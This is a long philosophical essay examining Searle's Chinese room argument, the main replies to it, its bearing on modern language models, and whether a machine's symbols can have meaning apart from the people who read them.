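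After a while Searle follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. To people outside, they look as good as his answers to questions about English stories, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. With the Chinese stories, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either. He says its understanding is zero, not partial like his own understanding of German.

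The Chinese room argument would work equally well with a Chinese speaker who knew no English and handled English symbols. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) criticises Searle for presenting a language with 1.3 billion speakers as unintelligible, but this criticism doesn't affect the argument.

### Earlier computers made of people

Other writers had already imagined people doing a computer's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Turing, who in 1948 described a "paper machine", a set of simple instructions in ordinary language that a person carries out by hand. Turing wrote one for chess. The person following it need not know the game. A string such as "N–QB7" may mean nothing to them, but an opponent would read it as a move. This raises the question of whether the chess player is the person, the person together with the instructions and the paper,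 or nobody.

The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich published the story *The Game* under the pseudonym Dneprov (1961). In it, all 1,400 delegates to a congress of young mathematicians agree to play a "purely mathematical game" in Lenin Stadium. Each delegate receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character takes this as proof that simulated thinking is not thinking.

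Ned Block's 1978 version uses the whole population of China. Every citizen has a list of telephone numbers and calls the people on it whenever their own telephone rings. The lists make the pattern of calls match the pattern of neurons firing in the brain of someone in pain. Block used this case, like that of the army steering a robot body, to argue against functionalism.

Searle replaced the crowd in Dneprov's stadium with one man who does all the work. This makes the case more vivid, because readers can imagine being that man and can tell that they would not understand Chinese. It also directs their attention to him, which makes it easier to overlook the question of whether the room as a whole understands Chinese. With Dneprov's crowd, it is more natural to ask whether the whole group understands Portuguese even though no delegate does.

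### The narrow argument and the wider one

Searle drew two arguments from the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the narrow one as a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving a falsehood from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
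3. So strong AI is false.

The thought experiment supports the claim that Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese. The conclusion follows if Searle is what runs the program, which many critics deny.

The wider argument comes from his book *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984):

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
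4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

Here the room and formal logic both support the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. A logician first defines the symbols and the rules for handling them, then interprets the symbols in a separate step, so the letters in the shape-matching device could stand for rain or for numbers.

A single room could in principle establish the premise that syntax is not sufficient for understanding, since one counterexample is enough. But the room would need to have all the right syntax and no understanding of Chinese anywhere in it, and Searle can vouch only that he himself does not understand Chinese.

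### The systems reply

Searle heard the best-known reply from people at Berkeley. They agreed that the man does not understand Chinese, but said that he is only one part of a system that also includes the ledger of rules, the stores of Chinese symbols and the scratch paper for his calculations. In this reply, the man is like a computer's central processor, and the whole system understands Chinese.

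Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the stores of symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. He would still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system would not understand Chinese either, because every part of it would be inside the man.

The computer scientist John McCarthy did not accept this. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the man Mr Hyde and the process in his head Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy holds that Jekyll does if he meets certain other conditions for understanding. In Robert Louis Stevenson's story the two take turns controlling one body, whereas in Searle's case Hyde carries out the program that specifies Jekyll. Block and the philosopher David Cole also compare the man who has memorised the rules to someone with multiple personalities.

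Searle anticipated this kind of answer. He replies that the two subsystems are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". This fairly describes what the man knows about the symbols, but applying it to the whole Chinese system assumes that the system knows no more than he does, which McCarthy denies.

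The memorising argument also has a logical problem. Searle reasons that if the man does not understand Chinese, no part of him can. The philosopher Jack Copeland replies that parts of people can do things that the people cannot. For example, parts of the brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even in people who could not solve them on paper. Similarly, the memorised system inside the man might understand Chinese even though he does not.

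Searle has a better point about evidence. He says the only reason offered for believing that the system understands is that it produces the right answers by running a program, and the thought experiment calls into question whether that is enough. He adds that if it were enough, his stomach might understand something too, since people can describe digestion as information processing. The comparison is weak. If the story changes so that the man enjoys his hamburger, the Chinese system's answer changes to match, as it would for countless other stories. Nobody has found a way of describing digestion that shows it doing this. But a defender of the systems reply still has to explain what the system has, besides good answers, that amounts to understanding.

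### The virtual mind reply

According to the related virtual mind reply, the room itself need not understand, because running a program can create a new agent distinct from both the man and the room. Marvin Minsky suggested this when Searle's paper first appeared, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. Similarly, a games console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, although the console itself is neither clever nor stupid.

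According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole developed the reply by looking at what the conversation would contain. Schank's programs answered a few questions about restaurants, but Searle means his conclusion to cover programs that can talk about anything. People outside the room could therefore ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or describe his breakfast, and his memories and opinions would have no effect on them.

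Cole then supposes that the program also answers questions in Korean. In outline, his argument runs:

1. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and beliefs, the Korean answers express another, and each answerer denies knowing the other's language.
2. If there are minds behind these answers, one understands only Chinese and the other only Korean.
3. One mind cannot both understand Chinese and not understand it, so there are two minds.
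4. Two different minds cannot both be identical with the one man who runs the program.
5. So if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than the man, and his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against it.

The "if" in the last line is important because a defender of Searle can say that the Chinese and Korean answerers are like characters in a novel. A novelist can write letters between two characters with different memories and languages, and nobody thinks this creates two extra minds. But Cole's case does show that the man's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence against there being a mind that understands it, since he would be just as ignorant if there were one.

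The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany the man's work without affecting his own consciousness. In a thought experiment that also bears on this, Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of the chemicals that wash over it. None of the neurons understands English, so they would find it incredible that their joint activity produces a person who does. They would be wrong, because Cole understands English. Someone who carries out a process may therefore be a poor judge of what the process produces.

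### The brain simulator reply

Some researchers at Berkeley and MIT conceded that Schank's program did not understand stories, but thought a program might if it simulated every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story and answering questions about it. They argued that if this program did not understand the story, then neither did the Chinese speaker.

Searle remarks that this is an odd reply for a believer in strong AI, who is supposed to think that the mind is a program and can be explained without studying the brain. He then changes the room so that the man operates a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When symbols come in, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and the right answers come out of the pipes. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that it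 would be absurd to say the two together do. He argues that the pipes reproduce the pattern of the neurons' firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

In the original Chinese room, Searle relied on knowledge of his own mind, because he can tell whether he understands a sentence. In the version with water pipes, he cannot tell from the inside whether the system of pipes understands, so he relies on a strong impression that plumbing is the wrong sort of thing to have understanding, much as Leibniz did with his mill.

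The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did, so the person keeps talking as before. Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, the person would at some point stop meaning anything by the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this to the room with the example of a patient, Otto, whose neurons are failing. Surgeons install artificial neurons, which Searle controls by radio from his room, following a program. Otto and Searle don't know about each other. If the artificial neurons do their job, the rest of Otto's nervous system works as it always did.

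It is hard to say when Otto would stop understanding. If he stopped all at once, a single neuron would have made the difference between understanding a language and understanding nothing. If his understanding faded, at some stage he would half understand a conversation while fluently insisting that he followed every word. The philosopher David Chalmers argues from such cases that if a series of small changes turns one system into another, it is implausible that only one of them has a basic mental property.

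Searle can accept that Otto's understanding disappears while his behaviour continues, just as consciousness disappears in Searle's own silicon-chip case. He can also say that the chips might preserve understanding. He considers it an empirical question whether materials other than neurons have the right causal powers, and allows that Martians with different brains might have minds. But if the chips did preserve understanding, he would attribute this to their causal powers, not to the program they ran.

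Searle gives a similar answer to the suggestion of putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, since the camera's signals would just be more meaningless symbols to the man in the room. When his critics combine the robot with the simulated brain, he admits that people would find it irresistible to credit the result with a mind, but he thinks they would stop once they learned that a formal program explained all its behaviour. At that point, though, he is denying understanding because he is convinced that programs cannot produce it, which is what the thought experiment was supposed to show.

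### The intuition reply and the dispute over speed

Several critics think that the argument relies on a feeling that readers have no reason to trust. Block made this complaint in 1980, and Dennett called the room an "intuition pump". Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a machine think?*, illustrate the danger with the luminous room. According to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the example, a sceptic waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees that the room stays dark, and announces that Maxwell was wrong.

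The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves. But an arm can shake it only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, so the sceptic sees nothing. The Churchlands argue that a person who imagines a man shuffling slips of paper and notices no understanding is in a similar position.

The comparison shows how the intuition could mislead, but not that it does. Physicists can state exactly what the slow waves lack, and can detect them with instruments. Nobody has a comparable theory of how shuffling more symbols faster would produce understanding. Searle can also point out that magnets have physical powers that explain light, whereas in his view a formal program can only produce its own next stage. The Churchlands agree with him that the room does not understand Chinese. They think it uses the wrong kind of computation, and that brains work by transforming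 patterns of activity across a network rather than by applying rules to symbols.

The room would be slow. Suppose the man were running a language model with ten billion adjustable numbers by hand. To produce one word, or part of a word, he would need roughly one multiplication and one addition for each number. At one operation a second, without sleep, that would take more than 600 years.

Critics disagree about why the room's slowness matters. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it distorts people's judgement, because they are used to fast understanding and do not recognise it when it is slowed down enough. Dennett makes the stronger claim that speed is part of intelligence, because a creature that cannot work out what is changing around it in time to react cannot look after itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that being slow does not rule out thinking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia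 of Philosophy adds that Searle's argument is about understanding, not quick wits. If visitors from space thought a thousand times faster than people do, this would not show that people fail to understand their own languages.

Maudlin seems right about understanding, since someone who plays chess by post, with a week between moves, may fully understand the position. But Pinker's point still holds, because it is about how far readers can trust their reactions to a very slow process.

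Larry Hauser questions even the claim that the man does not understand Chinese. Searle, imagining himself as the man, writes that "it seems to me quite obvious" that he understands nothing. Hauser objects that this does not prove he understands nothing, because people can be wrong about their own minds. It is harder to believe that the man understands Chinese without knowing it. If someone slipped a note under the door saying in Chinese that the building was on fire, he would look up its symbols in the ledger instead of leaving.

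### Recipes, cakes and running programs

The wider argument does not need the man at all if its premises are true. Chalmers attacks it with a parody, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false, although each premise resembles one of Searle's. The mistake is to treat what is true of the recipe as true of the baking. A recipe on paper is not crumbly, but a cook who follows it sets off a physical process with flour, butter and heat. Dennett makes the same point about programs. A program on a shelf cannot even add two numbers, but when a computer runs it, electrical states cause other electrical states in a definite order. Nobody disputes that a program that is not running is insufficient for a mind. Believers in strong AI make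 their claim about running programs, and Searle's argument does not prove that those are insufficient too.

Searle had considered something like this in 1980. A running computer has many physical properties, but most of them have nothing to do with the program, because the same program could run on very different materials. He cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had explained how to build a computer from small stones and a roll of toilet paper. If silicon's chemistry turned out to produce understanding, that would be a discovery about silicon and would not help strong AI. The comparison with recipes is also imperfect because a recipe, unlike a program, specifies its materials, and following its steps with sand and gravel would not produce a cake.

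Searle and Chalmers disagree about which properties depend on a system's materials and which depend on its organisation. Searle says that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and simulated photosynthesis makes no sugar, and he considers understanding a biological phenomenon of the same kind. Chalmers agrees about rainstorms, but holds that some properties depend only on the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. Simulating a system that has such a property is enough to reproduce the property. For example, a computer that simulates a clerk alphabetising names produces an alphabetised list.

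Functionalists and their opponents were already arguing about whether a computer simulation of understanding would really understand, the way a simulation of sorting names really sorts them, or would be like a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet. Searle's 1984 argument cannot settle this without a further premise, that no causal organisation in a running program could be enough for meaning. In the 1990s Searle added a separate argument, that whether something runs a program at all depends on an observer.

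### A rulebook that nobody wrote

Schank's group wrote its restaurant script by hand, whereas a language model's rules come from training. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the journalist Robert Wright compares this training with evolution. Adjustments that improve the network's guesses at the next word are kept, as useful mutations are, although the adjustments, unlike mutations, are better than random. Wright says that a representation of word meanings forms inside the network even though nobody supplies those meanings. In an earlier Nonzero essay, *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, he concludes that language models have fatally undermined the Chinese room argument.

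That conclusion is too strong when applied to the narrow argument. Given enough time, the man in the room could do a language model's calculations by hand. He would look up a list of numbers for each Chinese symbol, multiply and add as instructed, and send out the symbol with the highest score. He could even carry out the training by guessing the next symbol in a pile of Chinese texts, checking his guess and adjusting the numbers. He would then have produced the rulebook himself and still not understand Chinese. Searle said that his conclusion held however the system was programmed.

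Searle says the rest of the system knows only which squiggle follows which, as if the rulebook were a long list of questions paired with answers. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that no such list would be enough. A Chinese speaker can add any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567, so a rulebook that passes for a Chinese speaker must be able to as well. A list that covered only additions of two numbers below 10,000 would need 100 million entries.

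The rulebook could contain a procedure instead. Suppose the numbers arrive as rows of Chinese digits, one above the other. Starting from the right, the man finds the shapes for 3 and 7, looks up the pair, writes the shape for 0 and puts a mark over the next column. That column has 2 and 6 with a mark, so he writes the shape for 9. After two more columns, he has written 12,390. Two hundred rules cover every pair of digits, with and without a mark, and they work for numbers of any length. The man does not need to know that he is adding, but the rules follow the structure of arithmetic. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1990) had likewise insisted that rules able to pass a Chinese Turing test could not be trivial responses to key words.

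A system that follows the structure of arithmetic may still not understand numbers. But Searle's image of writing "squoggle squoggle" after "squiggle squiggle" describes such a system poorly, and researchers can investigate what structures a trained model contains. Searle also wrote in 1980 that any intentionality computers appear to have is only in the minds of those who program and use them. That explanation needs adjusting for a language model, because its programmers did not write its knowledge of restaurants into it. A defender of Searle can still say that the meaning comes from the millions of people who wrote the training texts and from those who read the output.

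Some of Searle's former allies may now disagree with him. Like Searle, the philosopher Fred Dretske thought that adding machines do not literally add. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that states acquire genuine content through natural selection and learning, so a machine with the right history of learning could apparently have such content. The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark agreed with Searle only about systems like Schank's, and expected more from neural networks, which include today's language models. Searle would answer that an ordinary computer runs the network by doing arithmetic, which a man in a room could also do.

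### The argument in 2025 and 2026

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper argued that the room was useless because a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese was science fiction. This objection has lost most of its force. The psychologist Cameron Jones reported in early 2025 that people in a Turing test judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the human it was competing with. The Arabic news site Elaph, in *معركة خاسرة للبشرية* (2026), presents the Chinese room as the reason some researchers remain unimpressed by such results. Rapaport's *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (2025) also describes people who accept that language models have passed the test but agree with Searle that they are not intelligent.

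A software engineer told Elaph that chatbots do not really understand, because they can explain how a clock with hands works but would probably fail to draw one showing a given time. Unlike Searle's argument, in which the man in the room never gives a wrong answer, this objection depends on a failure that a later model might not repeat.

In November 2025, two months after Searle died, Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* defended the Chinese room argument as a guide to how AI computation differs from human thought. CafeF's *Biết suy luận lẫn ghi nhớ* reports that the writer David Weinberger uses the argument against claims that language models are conscious. He argues that a computer's symbols get their meaning from people outside it, while a person who burns a hand on a pot feels pain without having to interpret anything. He thinks Searle left the source of this difference unexplained, and adds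 his own explanation, that people have living bodies that can be harmed and machines do not.

Without relying on the Chinese room, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a language model's outputs could have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intentions lay behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. These claims are more definite targets for criticism than the intuition that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. Critics could deny that literal meaning requires those intentions, or argue that a model might have them.

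*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* criticizes both sides of the older debate. Supporters of the systems reply say that the whole room understands, but not where in it the understanding is or how to measure it. Searle can therefore always answer that this is not real understanding. The criticism is reasonable, but defining understanding so that it can be measured would not persuade him either. Schank had already offered such a definition, under which his program understood a story if it could build a linked chain of causes and events to represent what happened. Searle was asking about understanding in the ordinary sense, in which he understands English but not Chinese.

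### How far the argument reaches

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Stuart Eisenstadt distinguish two claims that people conflate as "strong AI". The first is that any program able to pass the Turing test necessarily understands. The second is that someone could build a computer that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding. They accept that Searle refuted the first claim but deny that his argument applies to the second.

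Searle's own statements support a similar limit. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) says that machines can think, since brains are machines, but he treats whether a machine could think just by running a program as a separate question. In 1980 he even said that a digital computer can think, in the sense that people can describe a brain as running any number of programs. Harnad (2005), in *Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, defends the conclusion that cognition cannot be just computation, which still allows for cognition in a machine that has something more.

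Even if every step were sound, the argument would therefore prove only that a program alone does not guarantee understanding. A given computer might still understand because of some other property it has. Searle says it would need causal powers equal to those of a brain, but he never identified these powers in a way that would let an engineer check for them. When critics suggested that people might one day build devices with such powers, he said he had no objection.

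Almost everyone accepts that the man in the room can produce perfect Chinese answers without understanding Chinese. Correct answers therefore do not show that whoever carries out the steps understands those answers. To conclude that nothing in the room understands Chinese, Searle also needs the premise that symbols have no meaning except what people outside give them.

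## Whether a machine's symbols mean anything apart from the people who read them

Searle stated this premise outright in 1989, when he wrote that formal symbols by definition have no meaning except what someone outside the system gives them. The claim is easy to accept for words on a page. The letters "gift" spell a present in English and poison in German, and nothing in the ink favours either language. Applied to a computer, the argument has four steps:

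1. People can read a machine's states in several ways, and the readings give the states different meanings.
2. Nothing in the machine makes one of these readings correct.
3. The people who design and use the machine choose a reading.
4. So any meaning the states have comes from those people.

If the argument is sound, a computer's states have only derived intentionality, like the French sentence about thirst, and showing this does not require the Chinese room thought experiment.

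### One gate, two truth tables

A logic gate is a small circuit. Suppose one has two input wires and one output wire, and its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. To use the gate for logic, someone has to decide which voltage stands for 1 (true) and which for 0 (false).

| First input | Second input | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
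| low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| low | high | low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| high | low | low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| high | high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

Some logic gates output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Engineers use both conventions, and no measurement could show that the gate is really one or the other, because both readings describe the same voltages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may interpret a computer's voltages as binary numerals, but the computer does not interpret them as anything.

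The choice matters less once the gate is connected to something. Suppose each input is high when a certain door is closed. One guard reads high as 1, takes 1 to mean "closed", and learns from a high output that both doors are closed. Another reads low as 1, takes 1 to mean "open", and learns from a low output that at least one door is open. The first treats the gate as AND and the second treats it as OR, but they never disagree about the doors. A third guard who took a high input to mean "open" would be wrong about the doors, however he assigned 1 and 0.

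So the wiring, and not only the reader, seems to affect what the voltages indicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly points out that a photograph of Turing is of him even if everyone who looks at it thinks it shows somebody else. If that is right, the argument can't conclude that people determine the reading just because nothing inside the machine does. The machine's connections to its surroundings might determine it instead, and several philosophers have based theories of meaning on this idea.

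A system may also become so complex that only one reading of it makes sense. A language model's network works with numbers, and a fixed table pairs each number with a piece of text. If an engineer shuffled the table, the network would do the same arithmetic, but the number for "wet" might come out as "Tuesday", and people would see gibberish. Codebreakers rely on something similar, since a long message in a simple cipher usually has only one solution that makes sense, which they find rather than choose. A critic can reply that a coded message has a right solution because its sender meant something by it, and that the model's output makes sense because people wrote its training texts. This is a fair reply about where the meaning came from, but anyone who makes it concedes that people are not free to read the machine as they like.

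### The adder that returns 44

An 8-bit adder is a circuit that adds two numbers, each stored as eight binary digits, which can represent the whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose someone enters 200 (11001000) and 100 (01100100). Their sum is 300 (100101100), which takes nine binary digits. The adder keeps only eight, so it drops the leftmost digit and returns 00101100, which is 44.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how people read the rows of digits.

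| Reading | Inputs | Output | Result as addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary whole numbers | 200 and 100 | 44 | wrong, because the sum is 300 |
| Whole numbers modulo 256 | 200 and 100 | 44 | right |
| Positive and negative numbers | −56 and 100 | 44 | right |
| High and low voltages swapped | 55 and 155 | 211 | wrong, because the sum is 210 |

Addition modulo 256 starts again from 0 after 255, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. In the reading that includes negative numbers, a row that begins with 1 stands for a number below zero, a convention programmers use every day. The same adder works for all of these readings.

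An engineer with the manual can say which reading is right, because the manual states what the adder is for. Without the manual, someone could describe every voltage in the circuit and still not know whether the adder had made a mistake. Fred Dretske, quoted in Egan's *How to think about mental content*, writes that a system has "something approximating meaning" only if it can get things wrong.

### Kripke's question

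The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a related problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. Quus gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. As Sprevak summarises the challenge, the sceptic wants to know what fact determined that she meant plus and not quus.

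Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, asks the same question about a computer. No matter how many correct sums it has produced, its next output might be "5", which might show that it was computing quus (which Feser calls "quaddition") all along. Kripke himself discussed machines in a long footnote to his book and in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript of one lecture, using multiplication as his example.

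No machine with a fixed amount of memory can multiply in the obvious sense of giving the product of any two numbers it receives. Such a machine can add numbers of any length column by column, as the man in the Chinese room did, because it only has to store whether to carry a 1. But multiplication requires it to store more as the numbers get longer, so it will fail once they are long enough.

One could instead consider a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, but Kripke replied that this is an abstract program, and that any physical object running it will sometimes make errors and eventually break down for good. Burgess defines a function called nultiplication, which gives the product of two numbers if both are below N and zero otherwise. N is a power of ten larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No machine will ever receive inputs that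 large, so anything a machine does that fits multiplication also fits nultiplication.

Kripke argues that we cannot establish that a machine multiplies by saying it would give the true product if it never broke down. Burgess considers this objection the most important point in the lecture. Physics can explain why a gear sticks or a wire melts, but not whether the event is a breakdown, which depends on what the machine was supposed to do. A machine that returns zero for two enormous numbers is malfunctioning if it is a multiplier but working correctly if it is a nultiplier. The philosopher Jeff Buechner, who has written several studies of the argument, adds that people know a machine has broken down only because they assume they know which function it computes. Without that assumption, the apparent breakdown might be part of its normal operation.

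The designer's intentions determine which function an ordinary computer is meant to compute. If engineers meant to build a multiplier and it outputs zero instead of the product, that is an error. But Kripke imagines a machine that fell from the sky and has no designer. Burgess points out that the brain is in the same position unless a god designed it and has told people which program it was meant to run. A person asked whether she is multiplying will say yes, but the sceptic can then ask what makes her word "multiplying" mean multiplication.

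### Stabler's wire

The computer scientist Edward Stabler argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that philosophers can escape Kripke's charge of circularity by adding only a small detail to their usual definition of physical computation. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, describes Stabler's example, a wire that carries pulses of voltage. If three pulses go in at one end, three come out at the other, and the laws of physics guarantee the same for any number of pulses, provided that nothing interferes and the wire works normally. Stabler concludes that the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives, and that it would do so even if nobody were interpreting it.

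Ramos-Díaz then supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and that nothing comes out if more go in. The wire now also fits a function he calls quidentity, which returns any number up to ten unchanged and returns zero for anything higher. He imagines sending the wire to Twin Earth, a planet where people use quidentity as their standard rule. People there would call the same wire an excellent quidentity device, while people on Earth would call it a very limited identity device.

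The dispute is therefore about Stabler's condition that the wire must work normally. A wire that melts when an eleventh pulse arrives is faulty in one piece of equipment but works normally in another, where an engineer has chosen it as a fuse to cut the signal off after ten pulses. "Normal" again seems to refer to the engineer's purpose.

But the example also limits what Kripke's argument can prove. If each pulse counts as one, the physical facts rule out the claim that the wire doubles numbers. They determine its output for every input from one to ten, and leave open only which infinite function these ten results belong to. Likewise, the 8-bit adder has a definite output for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs it can receive. A defender of machine meaning could accept these finite facts and give up the claim that a machine computes a function for infinitely many numbers. This concession would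 be harder to make about people, who seem to mean addition in general by "plus", although they will only ever do a finite number of sums.

Ramos-Díaz accepts that people follow definite mathematical rules but thinks no purely physical thing can, so he concludes that the human capacity for logic and mathematics is not purely physical. C. S. Lewis and Victor Reppert argued similarly about reasoning. Anyone who thinks that people multiply with their brains needs another answer to the sceptic, and most such answers would also support the view that machines can follow definite rules.

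Burgess discusses one answer developed by followers of the philosopher David Lewis. They think that some distinctions are natural, meaning that they are part of the structure of reality. If addition is natural in this sense and quus is not, then "plus" means addition because addition is the natural function closest to what people do. Burgess finds this unbelievable, though he does not claim to have refuted it. If the answer worked for a brain, it would presumably also rule out quus for a calculator that fell from the sky. It would help less with the 8-bit adder, because ordinary addition and addition modulo 256 are both standard parts of mathematics.

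### The dog, the soprano and the doorbell

Dretske argued that even if a machine's symbols do have a definite meaning, the meaning has no effect on what the machine does. Dretske, in *Machines and the mental*, an address he gave in 1985, uses the example of a police dog trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. Something in the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is present, and so is a sign of marijuana, and this sign makes the tail move. Dretske denies that the dog believes there is marijuana in the suitcase. The sign moves the tail, he says, but the fact that it means marijuana does not explain why the tail moves. When Dretske himself smells marijuana and wags his finger, he thinks the meaning of the sign in his brain does explain the movement. His argument about machines runs parallel to this:

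1. A system understands its symbols only if their meaning helps to explain what it does with them.
2. A machine responds to the physical features of its symbols and would do the same if they meant something else.
3. So the machine does not understand its symbols.

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes a later illustration from Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. A soprano sings a plea on a very high note and shatters a glass. The meaning of her words has nothing to do with why the glass breaks, and a meaningless sound of the same pitch and volume would have broken it too. Similarly, the adder returns 00101100 whether its users are counting euros or sheep.

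This argument goes further than the one from multiple readings, since it would apply even to a machine whose symbols had only one possible reading. But anyone who makes it must also explain how meaning makes a difference to people, whose neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals. Dretske answered that a sign can get its meaning from a correlation, and that a correlation can have effects. Someone who has often heard a doorbell and then found a visitor has learned to connect the two. This experience changes which of her nerve cells the sound activates next time, so that she goes to the door. In Dretske's view, the bell's meaning helps explain what she does.

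In *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, a German-language article on Dretske's address, Beckermann objects that dogs can also meet this condition. He imagines a dog, Hasso, whose owner rings a bell whenever there is food in the kitchen. After a while, Hasso runs to the kitchen when he hears the bell. By Dretske's own reasoning, the meaning of the bell explains why Hasso runs, although Dretske had said that dogs respond only to signs and not to what the signs mean.

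Beckermann then supposes that the owner starts ringing the bell only when it is raining. The bell now indicates rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen and is surprised to find no food. He ran because he had come to associate the bell with food, not because of what the bell now meant. People also respond to what they have learned to connect with a symbol. If a symbol could make someone shout "Fire!" just by meaning that there is a fire, she would have to react to a warning in every language, including those she had never learned.

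Dretske's test therefore seems either too strict or too loose. If the meaning itself has to cause the behaviour, people fail along with dogs and machines. If a learned connection is enough, Hasso passes, and a machine that learns might pass too. The soprano's glass would still fail, because it has learned nothing and would break the first time she sang the note.

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) argues that his calculator, Cal, thinks, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. He thinks most people accept both premises. Dretske had said that people do the adding and only use calculators as tools, partly because a calculator's symbols have no connection to the things they stand for. Hauser replies that this objection is weak for numerals, because nobody perceives numbers either. If a numeral for two only has to respond to pairs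 of things, Cal could use one to count two presses of its keys.

The reply shows that a demand for some connection to the world would be easy to meet, but it does not make the case for Cal convincing. When a shopkeeper enters a price, the numerals in the calculator refer to euros because of her, not because the calculator can count key presses. Hauser is more convincing when he asks critics to apply the same standard to people. Someone who adds a long column of figures by rules learned at school, without thinking about what the figures mean, is still calculating.

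### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett thinks the argument about meaning proves too much, because what makes a machine's meaning depend on people has a counterpart in people themselves. His example is a soft-drink machine made in the United States, which he calls a two-bitser. When someone inserts a US quarter, the machine goes into a state, Q, that "means" a quarter is present. Sometimes it also goes into Q when someone inserts a worthless metal disc, and people call this a mistake. But the laws of physics explain both reactions equally well. The reaction to the disc counts as a mistake only because the machine's makers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

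Now somebody takes the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and material as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine accepts them without any adjustment. But there, state Q means that a quarter-balboa is present, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

Dennett asks what the machine's state means when it accepts its first coin in Panama. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the state already means that a quarter-balboa is present. If the machine arrived by accident, the state means nothing at that point, though people may soon find a use for it. An engineer who examined only the inside of the machine could not tell these cases apart.

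Almost everyone can accept this about a coin machine. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is a kind of computation, dismissed the example when Dennett first proposed it, saying that such a machine has only derived intentionality. The disagreement begins when Dennett treats people the same way. He imagines that a man called Jones travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses, and sees one. Defenders of original intentionality think there must be a fact about whether Jones mistakenly believes he sees a horse or correctly believes he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks that once we know everything about Jones's history and surroundings, there may be no further fact to discover.

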